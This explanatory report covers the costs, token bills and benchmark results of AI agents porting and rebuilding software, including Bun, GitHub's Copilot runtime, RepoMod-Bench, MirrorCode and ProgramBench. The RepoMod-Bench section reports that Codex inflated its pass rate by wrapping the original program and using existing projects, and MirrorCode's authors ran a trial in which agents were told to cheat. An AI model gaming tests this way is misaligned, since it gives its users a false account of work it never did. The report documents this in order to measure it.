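GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime is the largest reported since August. The runtime manages sessions, tools and model calls for the company's AI coding assistant. GitHub moved it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), who led the project, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the port used about $120,000 of tokens and took 14.5 weeks.

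That is a similar amount of code to Bun's and a somewhat lower bill, but the work took nine times as long. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub replaced the old code piece by piece, in 128 separate changes, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Sumner had avoided this approach because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts, but it let the rest of GitHub's team keep adding features. The difference in wall-clock time is therefore a poor guide to how capable the models were. GitHub's port also probably took much more of its lead engineer's time, which the token bill doesn't include.

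GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer" and a team of agents. Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and wrote the code that lets other programs use the runtime. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub, who credits the work "primarily" to a single developer and estimates that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

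### A controlled test of porting

Companies are more likely to publish ports that succeed than ones they abandon, but a benchmark records the failures too. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) had agents port 21 open-source programs, ranging from 14 to 211,000 lines, into other languages. The agents had the full source code and up to four hours for each program, with no human help. They never saw the 11,616 tests, which operated each program through typed commands or web requests so that the same tests worked in any language.

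The team ran two models from late 2025, each in its maker's scaffold and in the open-source scaffold OpenCode. The table shows the average share of tests that the ports passed.

| Model | Maker's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.4% | 43.0% |

Success fell steeply with program size, averaging 91.3% for programs under 10,000 lines, 66.9% for those between 10,000 and 50,000, and 15.3% for larger ones. Nearly all the ports compiled, including at least three of the four attempts at the code formatter uncrustify, but none of those four passed a single test.

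Size is a rough guide at best, though. Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, produced a port of jq, a data-processing tool of 147,000 lines, that passed 47.9% of its tests, but its port of an accounting program a third as long passed only 7.2%. Each agent had one attempt at each program, so luck affected the results. One port of the code-counting tool tokei failed 96% of its tests because its line counts were off by one. An agent that could see even a few of the tests might have fixed that quickly.

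The agents also stopped well before the four-hour limit, with runs averaging between 16 and 39 minutes. For Hugo, a website generator of 122,000 lines, Codex wrote 1,059 lines and stopped. Many of the low scores therefore reflect unfinished work, and it is unclear how much the agents could have translated if they had kept going. In Anthropic's method, a script checks which files still have no translation and assigns them to agents until none are left, so an agent can't end the job early.

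Bun was more than twice as long as the largest program in RepoMod-Bench, yet its port succeeded a few months later. Sumner had a newer model, but he also had visible tests and far more computing power, and he gave the port a good deal of his own attention. His success therefore doesn't show how the new model would do under the benchmark's conditions.

Having the source also makes it easier to cheat. In an early trial on ten programs, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but in five cases it had written a thin wrapper that ran the original program, and in two others it had relied on outside libraries or existing projects. Li and colleagues banned both in the final version. Anyone who measures the cost of a port needs the same rule, or the lowest cost will come from a program that was never ported.

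### What the source code removes from the task

Porting a program takes less work than reimplementing it, because the agent does not need to run experiments to find out what the program does and can skip most of the design work. The new code can keep the original structure, so dozens of agents can translate different files at the same time.

Some design work remains when the new language needs something that the old one doesn't, as with Bun's memory table and its circular dependencies. More remains when the developer wants a different structure. Mike Krieger of Anthropic redesigned a Python program as he ported it to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Anthropic says the port took a weekend, but he ran the whole process three times and threw away the first two results. Anthropic also says "the main portion" used 27 million tokens, but not whether that includes the discarded runs, which a fair price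 would include.

The source code also doesn't provide tools that the new language lacks. Hugo fills in page templates with a system that comes with the language Go, and no existing Rust equivalent fully reproduces it. The best port of Hugo passed only 46% of the tests. Agents can also fail to reproduce a feature when they have all of its code. Those porting the calculator qalculate had the source code for its complete symbolic mathematics engine, but none produced more than basic arithmetic.

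The largest remaining job is checking that the old and new programs behave alike. Krieger had no ready-made test suite, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions and compared the results. Claude then designed further tests and ran them on four successive nights, fixing what broke. When Google ported the image library giflib from C to Rust, it used differential fuzzing, which gives both versions the same generated inputs and looks for differences. People still had to oversee the translation, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). In *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, Smith (2026) concludes that writing the code is becoming easier than proving that it works, based on Anthropic's port of the service that gives other companies' software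 access to Claude.

The falling cost of porting a program would therefore mostly show how cheaply agents can test and repair code, since they can already translate it very quickly. The cost would also depend heavily on the program's tests. Two programs of the same length could cost very different amounts to port if one has hardly any tests and the other, like Bun, has a thorough test suite written in neither the source nor the target language.

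## How are the AI's bill and the human equivalent calculated?

Sumner calculated the figure of about $165,000 for the Bun port by counting the tokens that the agents used before the merge and pricing them at public rates, so it is not a record of a payment. The prices that produce his total are those for Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's official rate card, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026).

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
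|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 5.9 billion | $10 | $59,000 |
| Output | 690 million | $50 | $34,500 |
| Cached input | 72 billion | $1 | $72,000 |
| Total | 78.6 billion | | $165,500 |

Cached input, the cheapest type of token, makes up more than two fifths of the bill. The text the agents wrote accounts for less than 1% of the tokens but about a fifth of the cost.

### Why cached input makes up so much of the bill

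An agent rereads the record of its work at every step, so the total it rereads grows much faster than the record. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 100 steps the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has reread almost 5 million tokens in total. After 200 steps it has reread almost 20 million. Until the scaffold compresses the record, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the rereading.

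Caching greatly lowers the bill. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that the provider compares the start of each request with text it has recently processed. Claude Code adds new text at the end, so nearly all of a request usually matches the previous one, and the user pays full price only for the new part. If all input had been charged at $10 per million tokens, the Bun port would have cost about $813,500, nearly five times as much as it did.

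Storing text in the cache costs extra. For Fable 5, Anthropic charges $12.50 per million tokens to keep text for five minutes and $20 to keep it for an hour. In an example from Anthropic, a user caches *Pride and Prejudice* (188,086 tokens) and then asks about it again. At Fable 5's prices, storing the novel for five minutes would cost $2.35 and rereading it 19 cents. Sending it twice without the cache would cost $3.76.

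Sumner's total seems to leave out this extra charge. It counts all the uncached input at $10, but the agents must have stored some of that text to read it back later. Storing all of it for five minutes would have brought the bill to about $180,000, and storing all of it for an hour would have brought it to about $224,500. The true list price of the port was therefore probably somewhat above $165,000.

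The bill for Carlini's compiler is harder to check. His agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. At Opus 4.6's list prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, that comes to $13,500, about a third less than the $20,000 he reported. Charges for storing text in the cache, or cached reads missing from his count, could explain the difference. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing a separate count for each type of token.

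Separate counts also make it possible to reprice an old job. Fable 5.2 costs less than Fable 5, and at Anthropic's current prices, Bun's tokens would cost about $89,200. That is 46% less for the same work, and three quarters of the saving comes from the lower price of cached reads. Someone who saw only the two dollar figures might think the model had become almost twice as efficient.

### What the token bill leaves out

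The cost of people's time can be a small fraction of the token bill or exceed it. If Sumner spent eight hours a day monitoring the Bun port, he worked about 90 hours, including three hours of planning. At an assumed $120 an hour, his time was worth about $11,000, or 7% of the token bill. If Faulkner worked 40 hours on vinext, his time was worth $4,800 at the same rate, more than four times the $1,100 that Cloudflare spent on tokens.

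Published totals also rarely include the cost of writing tests. Bun already had its test suite before the port began, so the bill excludes the work of building it. Preparing a benchmark task can be much cheaper. For each ProgramBench program, Yang and colleagues let an AI agent spend up to $3 each on compiling the original program, generating tests, and removing clues about how the original works inside, for a total of at most $9. Everyone who later attempts the task can use the results.

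Agents need computers to compile and test their code, too. Sumner ran the agents on a machine rented from Amazon, and the project's test servers tested 135 versions of the code. A full run consisted of 142 jobs across six platforms. He doesn't give a price for any of this. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists 8 cents an hour for hosting an agent's session. At that rate, 64 sessions running day and night for 11 days would cost about $1,350. Bun's computing probably cost more, because some of its tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes.

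Code that passes its tests may still need repairs. METR (2025) reviewed 15 code changes written by agents and found none that a project could accept without further work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each change that had passed the human-written tests, which comes to $52 at $120 an hour. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Bun's team still had 19 known faults to fix after the merge.

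The cost of failed projects is the hardest to see. Sumner's token count presumably includes his false starts, since it covers everything before the merge. But a company that spends $165,000 on a port and then abandons it has little reason to publish the cost. The average cost of published successes is therefore lower than what a company should expect to spend per success.

Discounts have the opposite effect. Anthropic negotiates lower prices with some customers, and its own staff don't pay for their tokens. It also charges half price for requests that can wait, but an agent can rarely use this discount because it needs each answer before taking the next step.

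Some of these omissions matter more than others for tracking progress. Leaving out the cost of writing the test suite doesn't distort the trend if every model works with the same existing suite. But better models should need less supervision and fewer repairs, and the token bill doesn't include those savings.

### Paying for failed attempts

When an agent sometimes fails, the price of one successful run understates the cost of getting a result. The cost per success is the expected spending until one attempt succeeds. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the formula is:

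cost per success = *c* / *p*

The average cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If attempts cost $250 and one in three succeeds, a user needs three attempts on average, so the cost per success is $750. A budget of $750 doesn't guarantee a success, because the chance that all three attempts fail is (2/3)³, or about 30%.

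The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that failures cost as much as successes. In practice, an agent may quit early, making its failure cheap, or keep trying until it uses up its inference budget. The example has an average of two failures for each success, so if a success costs $250 and a failure costs $500, the average total is $1,250.

The user must also be able to tell which attempts succeeded, which costs almost nothing with thorough automatic tests. If an engineer had to spend an hour inspecting each attempt, at $120 an hour, the cost per attempt would rise to $370 and the cost per success to $1,110. If nobody could tell the good copies from the bad ones, the user would have to choose at random, and further attempts wouldn't improve the odds of choosing a good one.

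Estimating *p* well takes many runs. For its public ranking of models, Epoch AI runs each MirrorCode task three times, which is already expensive because a run can cost thousands of dollars. But one success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If each attempt costs $250, the cost per success could therefore be anywhere from $275 to nearly $30,000. Combining results from many programs gives a much more reliable average, but the cost for any one program remains uncertain.

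The $251 for gotree is the price of one run, not a cost per success. That run narrowly missed MirrorCode's strict standard, which requires passing every test. If no run meets that standard, *p* is zero and the cost per success is infinite. With a pass mark of 95%, the gotree run counts as a success. A published cost per success therefore needs to come with the pass mark and the number of runs.

### Wall-clock time and the number of agents

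The gotree run took 14 hours with one agent, while the Bun port took 11 days with about 64 agents at its peak. Elapsed time alone therefore doesn't measure how much work the agents did. If all 64 had worked on the port without a break, they would have put in 16,896 agent-hours, or nearly two years of work for a single agent. The actual total was lower because 64 was the peak.

Even a small part of a job that agents can't divide among themselves limits how much time they save. If a tenth of the job has to happen one step at a time, 16 agents can finish at most 6.4 times as fast as one, and 64 agents at most 8.8 times as fast. No number of agents could finish it more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. These figures assume that the agents never duplicate work or get in one another's way.

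Teams can even be slower than a single agent. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, compared the two on ProgramBench using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead agent could hand parts of a task to workers, and it used between four and five on average. The teams' programs scored higher than a single agent's but cost three to seven times as much. The teams took about 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent when the lead waited for its workers to finish, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when it kept working.

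The teams were slower because they did more work. A single agent used its tools about 20 times per task before it stopped, while the teams used theirs between 44 and 140 times. In this experiment, the main benefit of adding agents was a better program.

The bill also depended on how the lead used its workers. When the workers only explored the original program and planned the new one, the team scored as well as when they helped at every stage, at half the cost. Having more than four workers write code brought little benefit, because the lead then had to fit together code spread over more files. However, Samway and colleagues found that workers helped most by writing code on a benchmark that gives agents the program's layout in advance. Anyone who wants a consistent series of measurements therefore has to keep both the number of agents and their division of labour fixed.

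Users can also pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the price. Compiling and testing take as long as before, so a whole job would speed up by less than that. Slow equipment can also make a job take longer. Sumner forgot to raise the default limit on disk speed for his rented machine, and a single slow search could hold up all the agents for minutes. The 11 days include those delays, which were due to his computer rather than the model.

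### Estimating human work from lines of code

Software engineers have long estimated the cost of a program from its length. One of the best-known methods is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which Barry Boehm published in 1981. He fitted its formulas to data from past projects. The basic version is:

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

A person-month is the work one person does in a month. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, a program twice as long takes a little more than twice the effort.

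Several estimates of the cost of replacing open-source software use this formula. Wheeler (2001), in *More Than a Gigabuck*, applied it to Red Hat Linux 7.1, which consists of the Linux kernel and the programs distributed with it and has over 30 million lines of code. He estimated that redeveloping it would take about 8,000 person-years and cost more than $1 billion, based on an average programmer's salary of $56,286 multiplied by 2.4 to cover overheads such as offices and equipment.

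McPherson, Proffitt and Hale-Evans repeated the exercise for the Linux Foundation in *Estimating the Total Development Cost of a Linux Distribution* (2008). Fedora 9, a later relative of Red Hat Linux, had 204.5 million lines of code, and the formula gave an estimate of about 59,000 person-years and $10.8 billion to develop it.

The result depends heavily on the constants in the formula. According to Wheeler, the kernel developer Ingo Molnar cited an estimate from the basic version of 15,632 person-months, or $176 million, for a Linux kernel of 4.3 million lines. Wheeler argued that a kernel is more complex than ordinary software and needs a different version, with 4.65 in place of 2.4 and an exponent of 1.12. McPherson and colleagues used that version for a kernel of 6.8 million lines and got about 90,700 person-months, or $1.4 billion. The basic version would have given about 25,300 person-months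 for the same code, less than a third as many.

Counting lines also ignores deleted code. McPherson and colleagues point out that kernel developers put much of their effort into changing and removing code, which leaves no extra lines to count.

### Why the estimates for gotree and Bun disagree

Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code, for which the basic formula gives about 44 person-months, or 191 weeks of one person's work. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need only 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it, so the formula's estimate is 11 to 96 times as high.

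Much of the gap probably exists because copying a product takes less work than developing one. COCOMO covers design, testing, management and user manuals as well as coding. An engineer rebuilding gotree would already have the manual and many of the tests, and could work alone, without a manager. COCOMO already leaves out the work of setting requirements, so having an existing program as the specification explains less of the gap than it might seem to.

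COCOMO is also based on projects from before 1981, and programmers now have far better tools. It starts from the length of the original program, although a copy that reproduces only the tested behaviour may be shorter.

These differences all have effects in the same direction, but no measurements show how much each one contributes. Epoch AI's estimate isn't a measurement either, and its upper end is more than eight times its lower end. It is still the better guide of the two because it concerns the actual task.

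The gap is also wide for the Bun port. The basic formula gives about 147 person-years for 535,496 lines of Zig, which is 49 times Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year. But the formula is meant for new programs, so it is a poor fit for a port.

### Turning human time into a ratio

Converting these estimates to dollars requires an hourly rate. An employer that pays a programmer $104,000 a year would spend about $120 an hour in total, using Wheeler's multiplier of 2.4 and a working year of 2,080 hours. At that rate and 40 hours a week, rebuilding gotree by hand would cost between $9,600 and $81,600. The table compares these and the other estimates with the token bills.

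| Program | Source of the human estimate | Human effort | Human cost | Token bill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | Epoch AI, low end | 2 weeks | $9,600 | $251 | 38 |
| gotree | Epoch AI, high end | 17 weeks | $81,600 | $251 | 325 |
| gotree | Basic COCOMO | 44 person-months | About $917,000 | $251 | About 3,700 |
| Bun | Sumner | 3 person-years | About $749,000 | $165,500 | 4.5 |
| Bun | Basic COCOMO | 147 person-years | About $36.6 million | $165,500 | About 220 |

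A company could use this table to advertise the same AI rebuild of gotree as either 38 or 3,700 times cheaper than having people do it. The difference between the two programs is also hard to interpret. Bun's ratio may be lower because the agents used their tokens less efficiently, or because Sumner was cautious when he guessed how long people would take. The ratios also leave out the cost of supervising the agents, although the gotree agents had no supervision during the run.

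A high ratio doesn't mean anyone saved that much money. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the port, and would have kept fixing the Zig version's bugs instead. Epoch AI makes the same point about OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool whose code is public. Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change made by 41 of the main contributors. It treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because people without AI would have built less or built things differently.

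The ratio can also change while the model and the task stay the same. McPherson and colleagues' estimate for Fedora 9 drops from $10.8 billion to about $8 billion if they use the programmer's salary from 2000 instead of 2008. Higher wages would likewise make AI look cheaper by comparison, even if its cost didn't change.

The dollar cost of rebuilding the same program, tracked across models, is much more reliable than any of these ratios because it comes from recorded token counts and prices and requires no estimate of human work. If a later model rebuilds gotree to the same standard for $125, the cost will have halved, whether an engineer would have needed two weeks or 17.

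## What do controlled benchmarks of rebuilding find?

Tracking the cost of a rebuild from one model to the next requires a fixed program, fixed conditions and a record of failed attempts. Companies' accounts of their own projects rarely provide all three, but two benchmarks from 2026, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, do. In both, agents reimplement command-line programs without the source code or internet access.

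The first results from MirrorCode and ProgramBench seemed to contradict each other. On 10 April, Epoch AI and METR released early MirrorCode results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Less than a month later, Yang and colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard reported that none of nine models had fully rebuilt any of ProgramBench's 200 programs.

### MirrorCode

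The April results covered four programs. The full benchmark, which Epoch AI announced in June, has 25, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. Agents get the original program, its documentation and example tests to check their code against.

The tests, hundreds or thousands per program, come from the programs' own test suites, real-world data and cases written with a language model's help. The new program has to match the original's error messages as well as its ordinary output. Epoch AI holds out an average of 34% of the tests. The solve rate is the share of tasks on which every test passes, including those held out.

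Epoch AI scores the agent's code in a separate environment without the original program, to rule out wrappers like the ones in RepoMod-Bench's early trial. It also told agents to cheat in a trial, and none succeeded against the current scaffold.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at the June launch, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Every model failed on the most complex programs. The benchmark's makers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

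Epoch AI reports that Opus 4.7's copy of gotree did not count as solved because it failed one test, which checks an unusual case in a little-used command for changing date annotations. Gotree has more than 40 commands, and most of its users would probably never notice the difference.

The longest run that Epoch AI describes lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human help. It took about 33 times as long as the 14-hour gotree run but cost only ten times as much, at about $137 a day compared with about $430. Duration and cost can therefore give quite different impressions of how much bigger one job is than another. The $2,600 is the price of one attempt, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

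Epoch AI deliberately allowed such large attempts. Many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 of computing per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. In the April trials, Opus 4.6 failed to rebuild Pkl, a configuration language, within a billion tokens, which cost $550. One of MirrorCode's authors thought it might succeed with more tokens. If so, failure under a small budget would not show that a model is incapable of the task.

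MirrorCode also has two sets of conditions, and their scores are not comparable. The paper covers all 25 programs, while the leaderboard that Epoch AI keeps updating covers the 15 medium and large ones. The table lists both alongside ProgramBench.

| | MirrorCode, paper | MirrorCode, leaderboard | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 25 | 15 | 200 |
| Language of the new code | Six languages for small and medium programs | Two, generally Go and Ada | Agent's choice |
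| Tests shown to the agent | About two thirds | About two thirds | None |
| Token budget per attempt | 1 billion, except for large programs | 10 billion | No limit |
| Time limit | None | 7 days | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |

It isn't obvious whether MirrorCode is harder in the paper's setting or the leaderboard's. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and requires half the rebuilds to be in a less common language, usually Ada, both of which should lower scores. Its one-week time limit would also have cut off the 19-day run. But it gives most attempts ten times as many tokens. A model that scored 56% in the paper could therefore score higher or lower on the leaderboard.

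Running the leaderboard is expensive. With 15 programs, two languages and three attempts at each task, every model needs 90 runs. If each cost as much as the gotree run, the total would be about $22,600 per model. Epoch AI has published 22 programs for others to use and keeps three private.

### ProgramBench

Yang and colleagues wanted enough programs to compare models statistically, so they left most of the preparation, including the tests, to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents that later try to rebuild a program can't read its file, so they can't convert it back into source code. They choose the programming language and the structure themselves.

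The test-writing agent had the program's source code. It measured which lines its tests ran, then wrote more tests to reach the rest. One test for the compression tool zstd compresses random data, changes one byte of the result and checks that zstd detects the damage. The tests check what a program prints, the files it creates and the exit code it returns when it finishes.

Computer-written tests can be too easy. In an early version, a dummy program that did nothing useful passed 18.5% of the tests. An automatic filter then flagged weak tests, such as those checking only whether the program finished normally, and the agent had to revise them. This cut the dummy's pass rate to 3.7%, and the team deleted the tests it still passed. The final collection has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

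All nine models had a solve rate of zero at launch. Yang and colleagues also reported a near-solve rate, the share of tasks on which a model passes at least 95% of the tests. The last column of the table divides the cost per task by that rate.

| Model | Near-solve rate | Model calls per task | Cost per task | Cost per near-solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 | $127 |
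| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 | $455 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 | About $1,690 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94 | $1.51 | None achieved |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 16 | $0.33 | None achieved |

Sonnet 4.6 has a lower price per token than the Opus models, but it cost the most per task because it took many more steps. GPT-5.4 was very cheap but had no near-solves. The cost of an attempt on this benchmark can't serve as the cost of a rebuild, because almost all attempts at launch failed.

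The figures in the last column also call for caution. Opus 4.7's $127 is the cost of running the whole benchmark divided by the six programs it nearly solved. Those were probably among the easiest, so $127 is a poor estimate of what a near-perfect copy of a given program would cost. The figures are also unstable because there were so few successes. For example, the official leaderboard of 11 May put Sonnet 4.6's near-solve rate at 1.0%, which would raise its cost per near-solve to about $2,700.

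### How quickly the scores rose

The zero result lasted about a week, until GPT-5.5 rebuilt cmatrix, a program that fills a terminal window with falling characters in the style of the film *The Matrix*. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), John Yang called cmatrix one of the easiest programs in the collection. GPT-5.5 wrote its copy entirely in Python, although the original is in another language.

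The same model scored very differently depending on how much it reasoned before acting. On the leaderboard that Yang and colleagues published on 11 May, GPT-5.5 had a near-solve rate of 1.5% (three programs) at its default setting, 5.0% at "high" and 13.5% (27 programs) at "xhigh". Opus 4.7 also improved, from 3.0% to 4.5%. Comparisons between models from different months therefore need to state the reasoning setting, because changing it can affect the score more than changing the model.

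In the interview, soon after the launch, Yang guessed that a model might reach 80% complete solves in a year or a year and a half. At the time, the best model had one. Near-solves could reach 80% sooner, because a program can count as nearly solved while still failing dozens of tests, and fixing those last failures may take much longer than the rest of the work.

### Why the spring results looked so different

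One of MirrorCode's authors found ProgramBench's result of zero hard to reconcile with his team's results, in which Opus 4.6 rebuilt almost every MirrorCode program up to the size of gotree. He suspected that Yang and colleagues had not gotten the models to perform as well as they could, that some tasks were unfair or impossible under the rules, or both.

At launch, models completed none of the programs in ProgramBench, not even the smallest, so the inclusion of huge programs can't explain the result. The benchmark contains FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter, which would be very hard for anyone to rebuild, but its median program is only about half as long as gotree.

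Feedback is a more convincing explanation. A MirrorCode agent can run visible tests, see which ones fail and keep fixing the code. On ProgramBench, the agent has to devise its own checks and decide when it has finished. In 98.1% of the launch runs, the agent chose to submit its program before reaching the time or step limit.

Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the limits did not hold the models back. They are right about the limits, but the figure is also consistent with weak elicitation, since an agent that can't see its failures has little to prompt it to continue. GPT-5.4 typically ran only 17 commands per task and wrote nearly all its code in one go. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed an existing file.

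Opus 4.7 used $251 of tokens on gotree, about 66 times the $3.81 it averaged on a ProgramBench task. Gotree is only about twice as long as the median ProgramBench target, so size is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A spending cap doesn't explain it either, because ProgramBench has none.

A simple scaffold is a less likely explanation than it first appears. ProgramBench uses mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, and argues that a scaffold tuned to a handful of tasks can greatly overstate what models can do. MirrorCode's scaffold is also simple, but it includes a tool for running the visible tests, which changes the task.

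In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve ProgramBench scores without showing the agent any tests. In their method, one agent only investigates the original program. It tries extreme inputs, triggers errors on purpose and combines options to see how they interact, then writes up what it finds under headings such as "Error patterns" and "Edge cases". A different agent then writes the code from this document.

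They tested the method on all 200 programs with four models, and the share of tests passed rose by between 6.9% and 21.3%. In one example without the method, GPT-5.5 used the ordinary scaffold to rebuild Gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates and has many groups of built-in functions. The model obtained the complete list of groups at its fourth step. Six of them never came up again, and the finished program lacked all six, which alone caused 126 tests to fail.

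In another run on the same tool, a smaller model read the correct description of a function and then wrote it incorrectly. It reorganised that part of the program five times and repeated the mistake each time, without going back to the documentation. More capable models may make fewer such errors, but written notes also give an agent something to check its code against. The improvement may not come only from the notes, because the investigating agent had its own allowance of six hours and 1,000 steps, which let the method use more computing.

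ProgramBench has been accused of unfairness because the agent that wrote its tests could read the source code, so it could test a feature that someone with only the finished program would never think to try. Yang and colleagues reply that an agent can observe anything they test by running the right command. They reviewed all 200 programs and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation.

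A critic who examined the tests found an apparent exception in Seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences, where the tests use two subcommands that the supplied documentation does not mention. Other users complained that the documentation for FFmpeg was little more than a note pointing to an online manual, which the agent couldn't access. An agent can learn a good deal from a program's built-in help, but it can't look up a command if it has no way to learn that the command exists.

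Yang and colleagues also argue that the tasks are solvable "by design", because the original programs pass all the tests. This shows that a correct program exists, but not that an agent could discover every tested behaviour from the outside in six hours. Their argument better answers the complaint that the test files list many tests to ignore because the original program fails them. Discarding those tests is a safeguard, since a faithful copy couldn't be expected to pass them.

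MirrorCode's team vetted the programs by hand for fairness, which is practical for 25 programs but hard for 200. Yang and colleagues chose not to judge which behaviours are reasonable to test. They argue that such judgments are subjective, since the eighth decimal place is irrelevant in some programs but vital in one that calculates a satellite's path. Hand-picking may favour programs that suit AI, while automatic selection can let in tests that no agent could anticipate.

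Even carefully vetted programs are hard for people to copy exactly. An engineer who attempted some of MirrorCode's tasks by hand used generated inputs to look for unusual cases, and still doesn't recall reaching 100%. A skilled person might also have a solve rate of zero on a task, so that score is weak evidence that the task is impossible.

The number of tests matters as well, because a single failure spoils a solve. Suppose a copy has a 99.9% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. Its chance of passing all *n* tests is:

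chance of a solve = 0.999^*n*

By this formula, the chance of a complete solve is 80% for the program with the fewest tests (224), 46% for the median of 770 tests, and less than one in a million for the program with the most (14,645). The actual chance on large test suites is better than this because one misunderstood feature makes many tests fail together, but a long test suite still makes a complete solve much harder.

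This effect probably contributes little to the gap between the benchmarks for programs of ordinary size. If Epoch AI held out the average share of gotree's 2,001 tests, the agent had to pass about 680 without seeing them, which is close to ProgramBench's median. But it had also seen about 1,300 similar tests, which showed it the commands, formats and error messages that counted. Giving ProgramBench agents two thirds of their tests, with nothing else changed, would show how much of the gap came from seeing tests.

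GPT-5.5's results in May weaken the claim that the tasks were impossible, at least for some programs. It passed 95% of the tests on 27 of them, so most of what those tests check must be either discoverable or learned in training. Its near-solves also rose ninefold with a higher reasoning setting, so low scores partly reflected how the team ran the models. A few tests could still be undiscoverable, as with seqtk's subcommands. They would barely affect the near-solve rate but could keep the solve rate permanently below 100%.

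### What passing the tests establishes

A near-solved copy can lack an entire feature. For a program with the median number of tests, 770, a copy can fail 38 and still count as near-solved. For the program with 14,645 tests, it can fail 732. Those failures may all belong to one command that some users depend on. ProgramBench therefore ranks models by complete solves, and reports near-solves only because there have been too few complete solves to separate the models.

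They are even more wary of the average share of tests passed. Every program has some very easy tests, such as asking it to print its help text, so an agent can get a respectable average without reproducing anything useful. The Decoder reports that even failed MirrorCode rebuilds typically pass 90% or more of the tests. The tests that a rebuild fails may cover the hardest part of the program.

A complete solve is much better evidence, but the copy may still fail in some uses. If it passes *n* tests chosen at random from the ways people use the program, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3/*n* of all uses. For 770 tests, the limit is about 0.4%, so a copy that people run 10,000 times a day could still fail almost 40 times a day.

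Even that estimate assumes that the benchmarks' tests are a random sample of real use, and they are not. ProgramBench's agent wrote most of its tests to reach particular lines of code. A rarely used option may therefore have as many tests as a feature people use every day, so the failure rate in practice could be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

The tests also miss parts of many programs. In a sample of 100 programs, ProgramBench's generated tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original's lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. That comparison favors the generated tests, because many of the developers' tests were written to check small pieces of code, not the whole program. Among 12 projects with tests of the whole program, the developers' tests ran slightly more of the code than ProgramBench's, 66.1% compared with 62.2%.

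Test coverage varies widely between programs. The generated tests ran 82% of the lines in jq, which processes data, but 47% in FFmpeg and 13% in Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code. A copy of Doxygen could therefore pass every test with most of the original's features missing, and it would cost much less to write than a complete copy. Even the lines that the tests do run are tested with only a few of the possible inputs.

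Neither benchmark grades speed, memory use or security. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a solution could be orders of magnitude slower than the original and still pass. This is a real risk because agents wrote 36% of their ProgramBench solutions in Python, which usually runs much more slowly than the languages of the originals. Carlini's compiler and Cloudflare's vinext also passed large numbers of tests, but outsiders then found that the compiler produced slow code and vinext had security holes.

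The new code is also shorter and organized differently. ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Agents used a median of three files where people had used 15, and they wrote fewer but longer functions. Some of the reduction may come from leaving out features that the tests don't check. Using fewer files isn't a fault in itself, since some programmers prefer it. However, nobody graded whether another developer could understand and extend the code.

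Yang sees this as a limit of his own benchmark. He told Snorkel AI that a model that solved 80% of the tasks with single files of Python would have achieved something meaningful, but "we can ask more out of the models". The benchmarks cover the cost of producing a working program but omit the cost of changing it later, which could be higher or lower than for the original.

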